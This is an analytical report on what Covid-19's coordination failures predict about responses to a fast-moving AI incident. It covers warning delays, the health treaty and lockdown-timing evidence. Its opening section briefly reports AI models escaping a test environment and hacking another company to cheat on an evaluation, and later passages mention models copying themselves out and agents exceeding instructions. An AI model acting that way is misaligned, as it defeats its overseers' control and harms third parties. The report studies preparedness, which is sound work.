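# What the coordination failures of Covid-19 predict about responses to a fast-moving AI incident

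## What is a fast-moving AI incident, and why compare it with Covid-19?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through malfunction, misuse or unintended action. In a malfunction, software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid might misread its inputs and cut off power to a city. In a case of misuse, the system works as designed, but a person uses it to cause harm. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US government's readiness, describes a scenario in which users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

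Unintended action mostly concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using other computers. An agent can go outside the limits its operators set even when no user is malicious. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, Fortune).

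An AI emergency is an AI incident that may cause severe harm within hours or days and needs action by more than one organisation. Most AI incidents don't meet both conditions. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice for a year may do a great deal of damage, but officials have time to study it. If one company can switch off a faulty model in a minute, it doesn't need to coordinate with anyone else.

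Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines it more loosely as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the first, stricter definition, an escape from a test environment is not yet loss of control if the developer can still stop the model. The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so its maker cannot recall it or switch it off everywhere.

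The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has proposed definitions for regulators to share, and its definition of an "AI incident" is narrower than the one used here. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that an incident requires actual harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, human rights or property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". A near miss, which causes little harm but reveals a failure that could have caused much more, may therefore not count as an incident. The broader definition is more useful here because warnings are most valuable before harm occurs.

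The OECD also uses the term "AI disaster" for the worst cases. According to the definition that the trade body techUK reproduces, an AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The term covers slow disasters as well as quick ones. Officials can apply it only once serious harm has occurred, whereas an AI emergency can begin while the harm is still only possible.

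Governments have not decided whether to class AI among fast-moving emergencies. Britain's 2025 National Risk Register describes AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2026) said that the science ministry has a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The "chronic" label fits gradual job losses from automation better than an AI agent breaking into a hospital network overnight.

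### Why Covid-19

People who plan for AI emergencies already borrow from pandemic planning. Wasil and colleagues took their approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, fields in which experts prepare for threats without knowing when or in what form they will come. One of their models is the White House office whose job is to detect biological threats, keep response plans ready and coordinate the agencies involved.

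Covid-19 is the most instructive case to borrow from because the world had prepared for it on paper. A binding treaty, a network of duty officers and a formal international alarm all existed before the virus did. The response still failed in four ways that later inquiries documented:

- Warnings led to action late: the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its highest alarm on 30 January 2020, and many governments waited until March to take strong measures.
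- Basic facts stayed in dispute, among them how the virus spread and where it came from.
- Countries closed borders and set their own rules separately, often against WHO's advice.
- Vaccines went first to countries that could pay, through vaccine nationalism: governments secured doses for their own population first, by advance purchase or export limits.

AI has no comparable treaty. Perhaps it needs one, but the pandemic is evidence of what happens when such rules exist and the people who must apply them have reasons to hesitate.

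### The five steps of an emergency response

In any emergency response, someone has to detect the event, notify those who need to know, verify what is happening, declare an emergency and act. Dolea (2023), who headed the WHO secretariat for the health treaty, described a similar chain for disease, from national surveillance to the Director-General, but the chain for AI has gaps.

| Step | Disease outbreak | AI incident |
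|---|---|---|
| Detect | Clinicians, laboratories and local health offices | The developer, the organisation under attack, or outside evaluators |
| Notify | A national contact office informs WHO | The developer informs the victim and, where a law or agreement requires it, a government |
| Verify | WHO asks the affected state, which must reply | No settled arrangement; much depends on the developer's own logs |
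| Declare | The WHO Director-General, after expert advice | Nobody at international level |
| Act | National governments, with non-binding advice from WHO | The developer, companies that host the model, and governments with whatever powers they have |

Delay can build up at every step, and it helps to measure three kinds separately. Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to its discovery by someone able to report it. Notification delay is the time from that discovery to telling those affected or the responsible authority. Action delay is the time from a usable warning to proportionate measures. A country or company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

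The AI column depends heavily on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by independent evaluators. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Even the developer can't monitor an open-weight model well, because other people can run and modify copies with little oversight. For the declaration step, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. There was no agreed trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance that obliges or allows someone to report, escalate or intervene.

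Notification can also fail simply because people do not know how to raise the alarm. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, some employees of an AI company see the danger building and could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said that most of the people needed to diagnose an AI incident, such as developers, data-centre operators and safety institutes, do not know Australia's emergency-management system, and that their first contact with it should not come during a crisis.

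### How the health treaty worked in January 2020

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* took effect in 2007 and were in force when Covid-19 appeared, though states have since amended them. The regulations defined an "event" broadly, as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so officials did not have to wait for mass illness before reporting.

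Each state had to assess events on its territory and notify WHO within 24 hours if it found that one might constitute a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm that the WHO Director-General can declare. The 24 hours began with the state's own assessment, not with the first case or the first suspicion. A separate annex required states to have the capacity to assess urgent reports at national level within 48 hours, so a report that reached the capital should have reached WHO within about three days. Local staff were supposed to report upwards "immediately", but no time limit was specified. The 24-hour deadline therefore applied only to the last part of the notification delay and did not limit the detection delay.

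For the assessment itself officials used a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the treaty. Four diseases require notification in all circumstances, as WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* notes: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For an unfamiliar disease officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
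2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. That is a low bar, but "serious", "unusual" and "significant" all require judgement, and the state making the judgement is also the one harmed by answering yes. A law article, *Updating the International Health Regulations* (2021), named the instrument's lack of clarity as one of the treaty's main weaknesses.

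WHO could pick up reports from other sources without waiting for a notification, but it had to ask the state concerned to verify them before taking any action. The state then had 24 hours to reply and hand over the information it had. WHO had no right to send inspectors. It could offer to help assess the event, and if the state declined, WHO could share what it knew with other governments when the size of the risk justified doing so. If a state had itself notified WHO of an event, WHO could not make that information generally available to other states until certain conditions were met, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. The drafters presumably meant this to encourage candour, since a state is more willing to report if its neighbours do not hear of it the same day. But it also meant that other governments might learn of a danger later than WHO did.

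The alarm required an extraordinary event that posed a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and might need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consulted the affected state. If they agreed that an emergency existed, the Director-General asked an emergency committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they could not agree within 48 hours, the committee also advised on whether there was an emergency. The committee was supposed to include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state could put its case to the committee but could not ask for a postponement, and the Director-General made the final decision.

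*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*, by Mullen, Potter and colleagues, examined the nine events that had gone through the process and noted complaints that the committees' stated reasons were opaque and at odds with the treaty. Part of the difficulty was that in 2020 the Director-General could either declare an emergency of international concern or not, with no formal intermediate level to use when information was worrying but incomplete. *Updating the International Health Regulations* lists this binary design as another main weakness.

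Once WHO had raised the alarm, it issued temporary recommendations, which the treaty defines as "non-binding advice". States could adopt stricter measures if these were based on scientific principles and available evidence and restricted international traffic no more than necessary. A state whose measures significantly disrupted that traffic had to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO could then ask the state to reconsider.

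The treaty had no penalty for a state that notified late, withheld data or ignored the advice. Governments in a dispute were to negotiate, and they could agree to refer it to the Director-General. Arbitration was open only to states that had accepted it. The treaty also had no rule for sharing scarce vaccines between countries, only a general undertaking to collaborate "to the extent possible".

### Three kinds of plan, and a test for them

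Proposals for AI emergencies fall into roughly three groups. One group consists of rules that require developers to report incidents, and sometimes near misses, to an authority. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider making such reports mandatory, with disclosure channels and protection for employees who speak up.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK government lacks the emergency powers it would need in an AI crisis, according to the lawyer Whittaker's summary of its report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The powers it wants include compelling technology companies to share information and restricting public access to their models, according to TIME.

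International early warning covers alerts between governments. Wasil and colleagues call for red lines, which are capabilities or uses that countries agree to prohibit, and for a way to share urgent warnings quickly.

This scheme does not clearly provide for verification. A reporting rule can give an official a developer's account that the official cannot check. Wasil and colleagues do propose stationing auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and such an arrangement would give a government its own source of facts.

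This report applies the same test to all these plans. It predicts that a Covid failure will recur if the incentive or gap that caused it is also present in AI and the plan does not remove it. Under the 24-hour rule, the state that stood to lose from an alarm also made the assessment that started the clock. A frontier developer is in a similar position, since reporting an incident may drive away customers or bring lawsuits. If a law counts the hours from when the developer concludes that an incident is serious, the gap remains and the prediction is that reports will be late. If the clock instead starts when an agent reaches a computer outside its permitted environment, and the victim or a resident auditor can also report, the developer's reluctance matters much less and the prediction is weaker.

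The test depends on correctly identifying the cause of a failure, which is not always possible because inquiries can establish that a government acted late more easily than why it did. The test can suggest whether a failure is more or less likely in an AI incident, but not how likely it is. It also misses failures that have no counterpart in a pandemic, such as an AI system interfering with the tools people are using to investigate it.

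## How far does an AI incident resemble a pandemic?

The argument over this comparison began in 2020 with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. The paper is about a gradual transition to advanced AI, not a single incident. It uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A gradual transition is supposed to give institutions the chance to learn from smaller failures, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these chances and that most institutions had wasted them.

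Health officials had learned from SARS, but those lessons did not apply well to Covid-19, which also spread through people without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the virus no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was general agreement, and risked looking like an alarmist. Krakovna expected similar problems with AI.

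Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, disagreed on several points. Shah expected the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour to change little as systems become more capable, so researchers should encounter weaker versions of a problem before it appears in a dangerous system. Most institutions acted on Covid within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI left years to decide. Shah added that the aim in AI is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease.

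Shah added that humanity had reduced Covid deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. Someone predicting only from that record should expect people to avert the worst of an AI disaster but still suffer a good deal of harm. Shah did not endorse this inference, but offered it in answer to people who list civilisation's failures and conclude that it must fail with AI too.

Other commenters objected that governments had failed at problems they already understood, and Shah conceded that this weakened the point about novelty. The other two points hold for slow takeoff but don't help much in an AI emergency, which begins after prevention has failed and leaves only hours or days to respond. Krakovna noted in the same exchange that what governments did in 2020, once they knew about the virus, bears most on AI dangers that develop over months, while their readiness before 2020 bears on slow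 takeoff. In an emergency that lasts hours, readiness probably matters even more, because governments would have almost no time to prepare further.

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, treated pandemic policy as a practice run for AI and judged that governments had failed it. Even after Covid, they had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and AI has far more money behind it than that research does. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in US federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order weakens this evidence a little, but it came five years after the outbreak and covered only one country's funding.

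Krakovna later found one reason for hope in governments' response to the Omicron variant, which was generally faster than their response to the original virus. This suggests that institutions get better with practice at handling warnings like those they have seen before. But some of the fast measures were of little use, such as the travel bans that Canada and Britain imposed when Omicron was already spreading at home.

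By 2026, politicians and commentators were drawing opposite lessons from the comparison. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks could lead to something as dramatic as Covid (cited in Vighi, *Preparedness*, 2026). Vighi distrusts such warnings and suggests that talk of preparedness may protect the economic system that created the risk. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that US Vice President JD Vance had likened attempts to regulate AI to the authorities' reaction to the pandemic (*Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026).

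Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with AI's dangers. Lind sees no single "AI" to regulate, only a tool with different uses in defence, commerce or medicine. This is a fair objection to treating all AI incidents as one kind of event, since a trading system and a medical chatbot fail in different ways. The objection is weaker for a general-purpose model that thousands of organisations use at once, because the same fault could appear in all those sectors on the same day.

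### Spread, attribution and remedy

An AI incident could grow much faster than an epidemic. The best evidence comes from ordinary malicious software. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, discusses the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom for them, and within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. WannaCry did not use AI, but an AI agent that could find new weaknesses as it went could spread just as fast.

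The number of sources is less predictable in an AI incident than in an epidemic. In an epidemic, every infected person can become a new source, so the number of sources grows with the number of victims. An AI incident can spread the same way if a program copies itself from machine to machine, but it can also have one source throughout if a single model on a company's servers attacks many organisations. These two kinds of AI incident might look alike from the outside for the first few hours, although the second is far easier to stop.

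The cause of an AI incident is in some ways harder to identify than the virus was. After Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, laboratories elsewhere could recognise the virus without knowing where it came from. The victim of a computer intrusion sees commands and network traffic, which may look the same whether they come from a human attacker, an AI agent following the attacker's instructions or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. The model's developer may be able to tell from its logs, if it runs the model itself and thinks to check them.

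Even when the facts are clear, officials may not know what kind of event they are facing. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a disease outbreak or a nuclear accident. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. Such an incident may be harmless or the early stage of something much worse.

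But responders don't always need to know who is to blame. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry on the first evening, and investigators tied it to a North Korean-linked group only after the attack was over.

Viruses adapt by mutation and selection, which can be slow. Covid-19 had been circulating for about a year before the Alpha variant became a serious problem. A human attacker who uses AI can change tactics as soon as a defence works, and an AI agent pursuing its own goal might do the same. An AI incident could also damage the means of responding to it, including communications, which health ministers could still rely on in 2020. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian responder, raises the question of who would keep channels open between governments if an incident compromised their normal lines of communication.

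A remedy can be available sooner in an AI incident than in a pandemic, at least if the incident is a cyberattack. No Covid vaccine existed when the outbreak began, and the first large vaccination campaigns started about a year later. Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but the victims, including much of England's National Health Service (NHS), had not installed it. A patch also costs almost nothing to copy. Other AI incidents have no such remedy ready. A developer may need weeks to find out why a model misbehaves and retrain it, and if someone uses a model to create a pathogen, the response after the pathogen's release is the same as for any pandemic.

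### Stopping a model at its source

The largest difference from a pandemic is that many AI incidents can be stopped by shutting down the model, which makes them easier to contain. Nobody could turn off the coronavirus. When a company runs a model on its own servers, users only send it requests and receive the results. The company can suspend an account, block a type of request or shut the model down for everyone, even without knowing where all the victims are.

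Shutting down a model may not fully end an AI incident. Programs that an agent has installed on other people's computers may continue to run after the model stops. If someone steals the model's parameters, or an agent copies them elsewhere, the developer no longer has the only copy. A shutdown can also cause harm. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the world's dependence on a few model providers as a risk in itself, since a simultaneous failure could disrupt banking, healthcare and food distribution. An executive may therefore hesitate for a day over a shutdown that could end an incident in a minute, for some of the same reasons that governments hesitated over lockdowns.

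The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut it off, and anyone who has downloaded the files can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Websites can delete the files, which slows new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies.

Containment then looks more like disease control, because responders have to find each place the model is running and deal with them one by one. They have some advantages over epidemiologists. The most capable open-weight models need expensive chips that few people own, so the companies that rent out computing power can cut off many users. Outside researchers can also examine the model and reproduce a failure without the developer's permission. But neither advantage lets responders stop a determined group with its own hardware.

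The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, its developer can restrict it or switch it off, but an open-weight model with a similar ability may be available for download before the end of the year. The delay gives people time to fix the weaknesses that such a model could exploit. They may waste that time, as Western governments did when they had a month to prepare for Covid-19 in early 2020.

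### What a delay costs

Suppose that harm doubles every *d* hours until someone takes effective action. A delay of *t* hours allows *t*/*d* further doublings, so it multiplies the harm by 2^(*t*/*d*). If the harm from an epidemic doubles every three days, a seven-day delay multiplies it by 2^(7/3), or about 5. If the harm from an AI incident doubles every six hours, a 24-hour delay multiplies it by 2^4, or 16. To keep the factor down to about 5, responders would have to act within 14 hours.

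The six-hour doubling time is only an illustration, but it shows why time limits designed for disease may not suit AI. Under the health treaty, an urgent report could take 72 hours to get from a national capital to WHO. In that time, harm that doubles every three days would grow twofold, and harm that doubles every six hours would grow 4,096-fold.

The formula assumes that harm produces more harm, which is often false when the harm comes from a single source that someone can stop. If an agent on its developer's servers breaks into one new organisation every hour, it has 24 victims after one day and 48 after two, so the second day doubles the harm instead of multiplying it by 16. The number of victims stops rising as soon as the developer stops the agent. The formula is also irrelevant when all the harm happens at once. If an agent deletes a hospital's records in one minute, the records are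 lost whether the alarm comes an hour or a week later.

Exponential growth also stops when it runs out of victims. If WannaCry started from one computer, 200,000 infections in a day imply a doubling time of about 80 minutes. Another day at that rate would have produced 40 billion infections, far more than there are computers to infect. A researcher stopped the attack by buying a domain name, because WannaCry's code checked whether that address existed and halted when it got a reply. Responders can't count on finding a similar flaw in another incident. But in a very fast incident the first hours matter most, and even a perfect response on the third day may come too late to prevent much of the damage.

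### Can one pandemic support a prediction?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied to Soares that Covid was just one example and that a government can be competent at one task while failing at an easier one. He suggested looking for cases that governments had handled well, such as the Y2K computer bug or the ban on biological weapons. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody much wants them. If so, the successful bans give little reason to expect similar success with AI, which many people want.

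Because bans are not emergencies, a closer check is whether the four failures of 2020 also appeared in other outbreaks under the same treaty. The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and the West African Ebola epidemic, which drew international attention in 2014, make a useful contrast.

| Failure in 2020 | H1N1 influenza, 2009 | Ebola, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings led to action late | No: WHO declared an emergency on 25 April, a week after the United States notified it of the first cases | Yes: Guinea notified WHO in March, and WHO declared an emergency on 8 August |
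| Basic facts stayed in dispute | Partly: early estimates of how deadly the virus was varied widely | Less so: doctors knew how Ebola spread, though many local people distrusted them |
| Countries acted separately | Yes: several banned pork imports, and China quarantined Mexican travellers | Yes: dozens of countries restricted travel beyond WHO's advice |
| Vaccines went first to those who could pay | Yes: rich countries had bought up most of the supply in advance | Not tested: there was no licensed vaccine to buy |

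Countries acted separately in all three outbreaks, so that prediction has the most support. Vaccine nationalism appeared in both outbreaks where there was a vaccine to compete for. The response was not late every time. It was fast in 2009, when officials were dealing with a new subtype of human influenza, which states must report in all circumstances, and governments had spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic. Either fact could explain the speed. The first would favour automatic triggers for AI incidents and the second would favour rehearsal, but one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

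After the fast alarm of 2009, the virus turned out to be milder than many had feared, governments were left with unused vaccine, and critics accused WHO of overreacting and of being too close to vaccine makers. An independent review later found no evidence of wrongdoing. The criticism plausibly made WHO more cautious about Ebola five years later, though this is hard to prove. If so, the three outbreaks are not independent evidence, because each response shaped the next. An AI authority that raised a false alarm in its first year might likewise be slow to raise another alarm.

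All three cases are still diseases, and the same organisation was responsible for raising the alarm. WannaCry provides a limited check on whether similar failures occur outside medicine. Victims had failed to act on a warning for two months, and the government's auditors found that some NHS trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Organisations therefore acted late and separately in a digital emergency too, even though the remedy was free and the British authorities were broadly competent.

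Wilkinson and colleagues also examine the 2008 financial crisis, in which governments did coordinate. They attribute this to harm that hit all the major economies at once, causes that experts understood, existing institutions, and authorities with the power to act quickly. Their paper is mainly about the rules that follow a crisis, and three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often each pattern occurs. But the contrast suggests that coordination would depend on the type of AI incident. A fault that stopped payments in Washington, Beijing and Frankfurt on the same morning would resemble 2008, while an attack by one country's model on another country's hospitals, with its origin in dispute, would be closer to Covid-19.

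## Why did early warnings of Covid-19 not lead to early action?

WHO heard of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Britain went into lockdown 83 days later, on 23 March 2020. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021) gives the fullest dated account of those weeks. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led the review at the request of WHO's member states. The Panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight, but most of the 83 days came after governments had received the warning.

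### From the first cases to the alarm

A lawyer for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) estimated that the first person caught the virus between mid-October and mid-December 2019, based on how the virus's genes had changed over time. The first reported case dates from 12 December, though doctors recognised it only afterwards. On 24 December doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. If those notices count as the discovery, detection came between two and eleven weeks after the first infection.

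The news spread beyond Wuhan within a day. A Chinese business publication reported one of the notices on the morning of 31 December, and WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes: an email from Taiwan's disease control centre, a system that scans the web for signs of outbreaks, and its China office, which had seen a public bulletin about 27 cases. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. On 3 January, WHO asked for verification under the health treaty, and Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. WHO alerted every government on 5 January.

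Some British scientists were worried by then. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the medical research charity Wellcome, read about the cases on New Year's Eve and texted a Chinese colleague, according to *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know* (2023), a memoir chapter that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published as evidence. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that a report from Wuhan's health authority had greatly alarmed him around 8 January because it seemed to contain evidence that a pandemic was under way.

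Information about how the virus spread came out more slowly. On 30 December, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat about seven patients with what looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him on 3 January for making false statements, which gave other doctors a reason to keep quiet. The Panel found that by the end of December there were signs that the virus was probably passing between people, but Chinese experts did not confirm this publicly until 20 January, when they also disclosed that health workers had caught it. In the meantime, WHO had said that such spread was possible. The Panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume it was happening.

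WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. On the second day, China locked down Wuhan, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths. The committee met again the following week, after the Director-General had returned from a visit to China, and recommended the declaration. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. In the Panel's view, the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the split delayed the declaration by about eight days.

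### February 2020

When the committee recommended declaring an international emergency, it advised that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Most did not do so, and the Panel called February "a lost month". It found that strikingly many countries took concerted action only in March, when cases were widespread at home or hospitals were filling up. On 4 February, WHO counted 176 cases outside China. By 11 March, when it first described Covid-19 as a pandemic, there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

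Britain is the best-documented example. Its scientific advisory group for emergencies, SAGE, first met on 22 January, the same day as WHO's committee, according to *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025). Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, also called February a lost month. The UK's governments already knew that the virus might infect up to 80% of the population in the worst case, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025). Yet Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, that month, and government activity slowed during the school half-term break, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Social Care Today, 2025).

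England recorded its first death on 5 March. A week later the government asked people with a fever or a persistent cough to stay at home. On 16 March it advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

| Delay | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First human infection, between mid-October and mid-December | Wuhan's notices to hospitals, 30 December | 2 to 11 weeks |
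| Notification that there was an outbreak | 30 December | WHO's alert to all governments, 5 January | 6 days |
| Notification that the virus spread between people | First signs, late December | Chinese confirmation, 20 January | About 3 weeks |
| Action, in Britain | WHO's alarm, 30 January | Lockdown, 23 March | 53 days |

The action delay in the last row depends on what counts as a usable warning and a matching measure. It is 63 days if counted from the Chinese confirmation on 20 January, and 46 days if counted from the alarm to the advice of 16 March.

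### What the delay cost

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021) provides the best-known estimate of how the timing of lockdown affected England's epidemic. Knock and colleagues modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately. Simulated people moved from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with extra compartments for care homes and the stages of hospital treatment. The team fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

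Locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). Locking down one week later would have raised them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). Two more weeks of restrictions at the end of the lockdown, in May, would have prevented far fewer deaths, about 8,300 by December.

So a week's delay changed the number of deaths by a factor of about two or three. Unchecked doubling every three days would give a factor of five. The effect was smaller probably in part because people were already seeing less of each other by mid-March. The figure also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions came earlier too. The estimate also changed during the work. The Independent reported an earlier version in which deaths fell from 36,700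 to 15,700.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) described the response as "too little, too late". The Inquiry relied on modelling when it concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. It also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

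The executive summary of Hallett's report stated that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. In February 2026, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty. He had also checked the scenario with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers. It moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 is not the effect of the lockdown date alone. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and stood. According to an Inquiry witness writing in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, most witnesses who criticised the timing favoured a date one week earlier, although the former health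 minister Matt Hancock thought it should have been three weeks earlier.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) summarised broader objections from two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that the model mixes the effects of law and voluntary behaviour. Both points are fair. They also argued, wrongly, that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine*.

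Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, did more technical work on the same model and found that, without very strong assumptions, infections were probably already in substantial decline some days before the lockdown. In *Covid and the lockdown effect*, Wood described a similar result for all three English lockdowns. If this is right, Knock and colleagues gave the legal order too much credit and the milder measures too little, though Wood and Wit added that lockdowns may still have had an effect. Even so, the delay would matter, because the milder measures also came late, and introducing them in early March would presumably have saved many lives without a stay-at-home order.

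Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a model to reported cases and travel data from individual US counties. In the version summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, starting the same measures a week earlier would have averted 62% of reported infections (95% interval 55% to 68%) and 55% of reported deaths (46% to 62%) by early May. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins cautioned that the model lumped all the measures together and that the results apply mostly to large, dense cities. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, reports that in Germany a five-day shift in timing changed the number of cases at least threefold.

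Not every study found a large effect. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions and found that the date of the order made only about a day's difference to when cases peaked, though the association was stronger for regions that acted late. But the timing of the peak is a poor guide to how many people die. Earlier action in England would very probably have saved thousands of lives, though it is much less certain whether the number was 10,000 or 30,000.

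### Why governments waited

The suppression of information in China explains part of the delay in January. The three weeks before China confirmed human-to-human spread probably mattered most in Wuhan, where the authorities could have acted sooner. But WHO had learned of the outbreak three days before police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about it, and most governments waited for weeks even after China confirmed the spread. Taiwan had no better information from Wuhan than anyone else, but on 31 December its officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers.

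The binary alarm explains even less. An intermediate level might have helped the divided committee agree in January, but once WHO had raised the alarm, it had no higher level to use. The Panel noted an apparent failure to understand this, and growing demands in February that WHO call the outbreak a pandemic, a word the treaty neither uses nor defines. Many governments acted soon after WHO used the word on 11 March, but by then they could also see patients filling Italian hospitals, so it is hard to attribute their action to the word.

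The Panel's explanation is that governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that while the consequences were uncertain, "wait and see" seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting. Holding a measure in reserve to learn more first is sometimes the better choice, but *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, a modelling study, notes that an epidemic growing as fast as early Covid-19 leaves effectively no time to learn before the decision. South Korea, by contrast, had only four confirmed cases when its officials asked companies to develop tests on 27 January, and they approved the first one on 4 February.

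There is less direct evidence for fear of a false alarm, though it fits what some British politicians did. In a speech on 3 February, Johnson warned that panic might lead to trade barriers beyond what was medically rational. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that the prime minister had called Covid-19 the new swine flu, meaning the mild pandemic of 2009. Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by then, so his account needs some caution.

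Taiwan and South Korea remembered damaging outbreaks. SARS had hit Taiwan in 2003, and in 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea and cost the country 2.6 billion dollars in lost tourism. After that, a false alarm seems minor by comparison. But SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, which didn't move as early as Taiwan, so the memory of an outbreak isn't enough to ensure early action.

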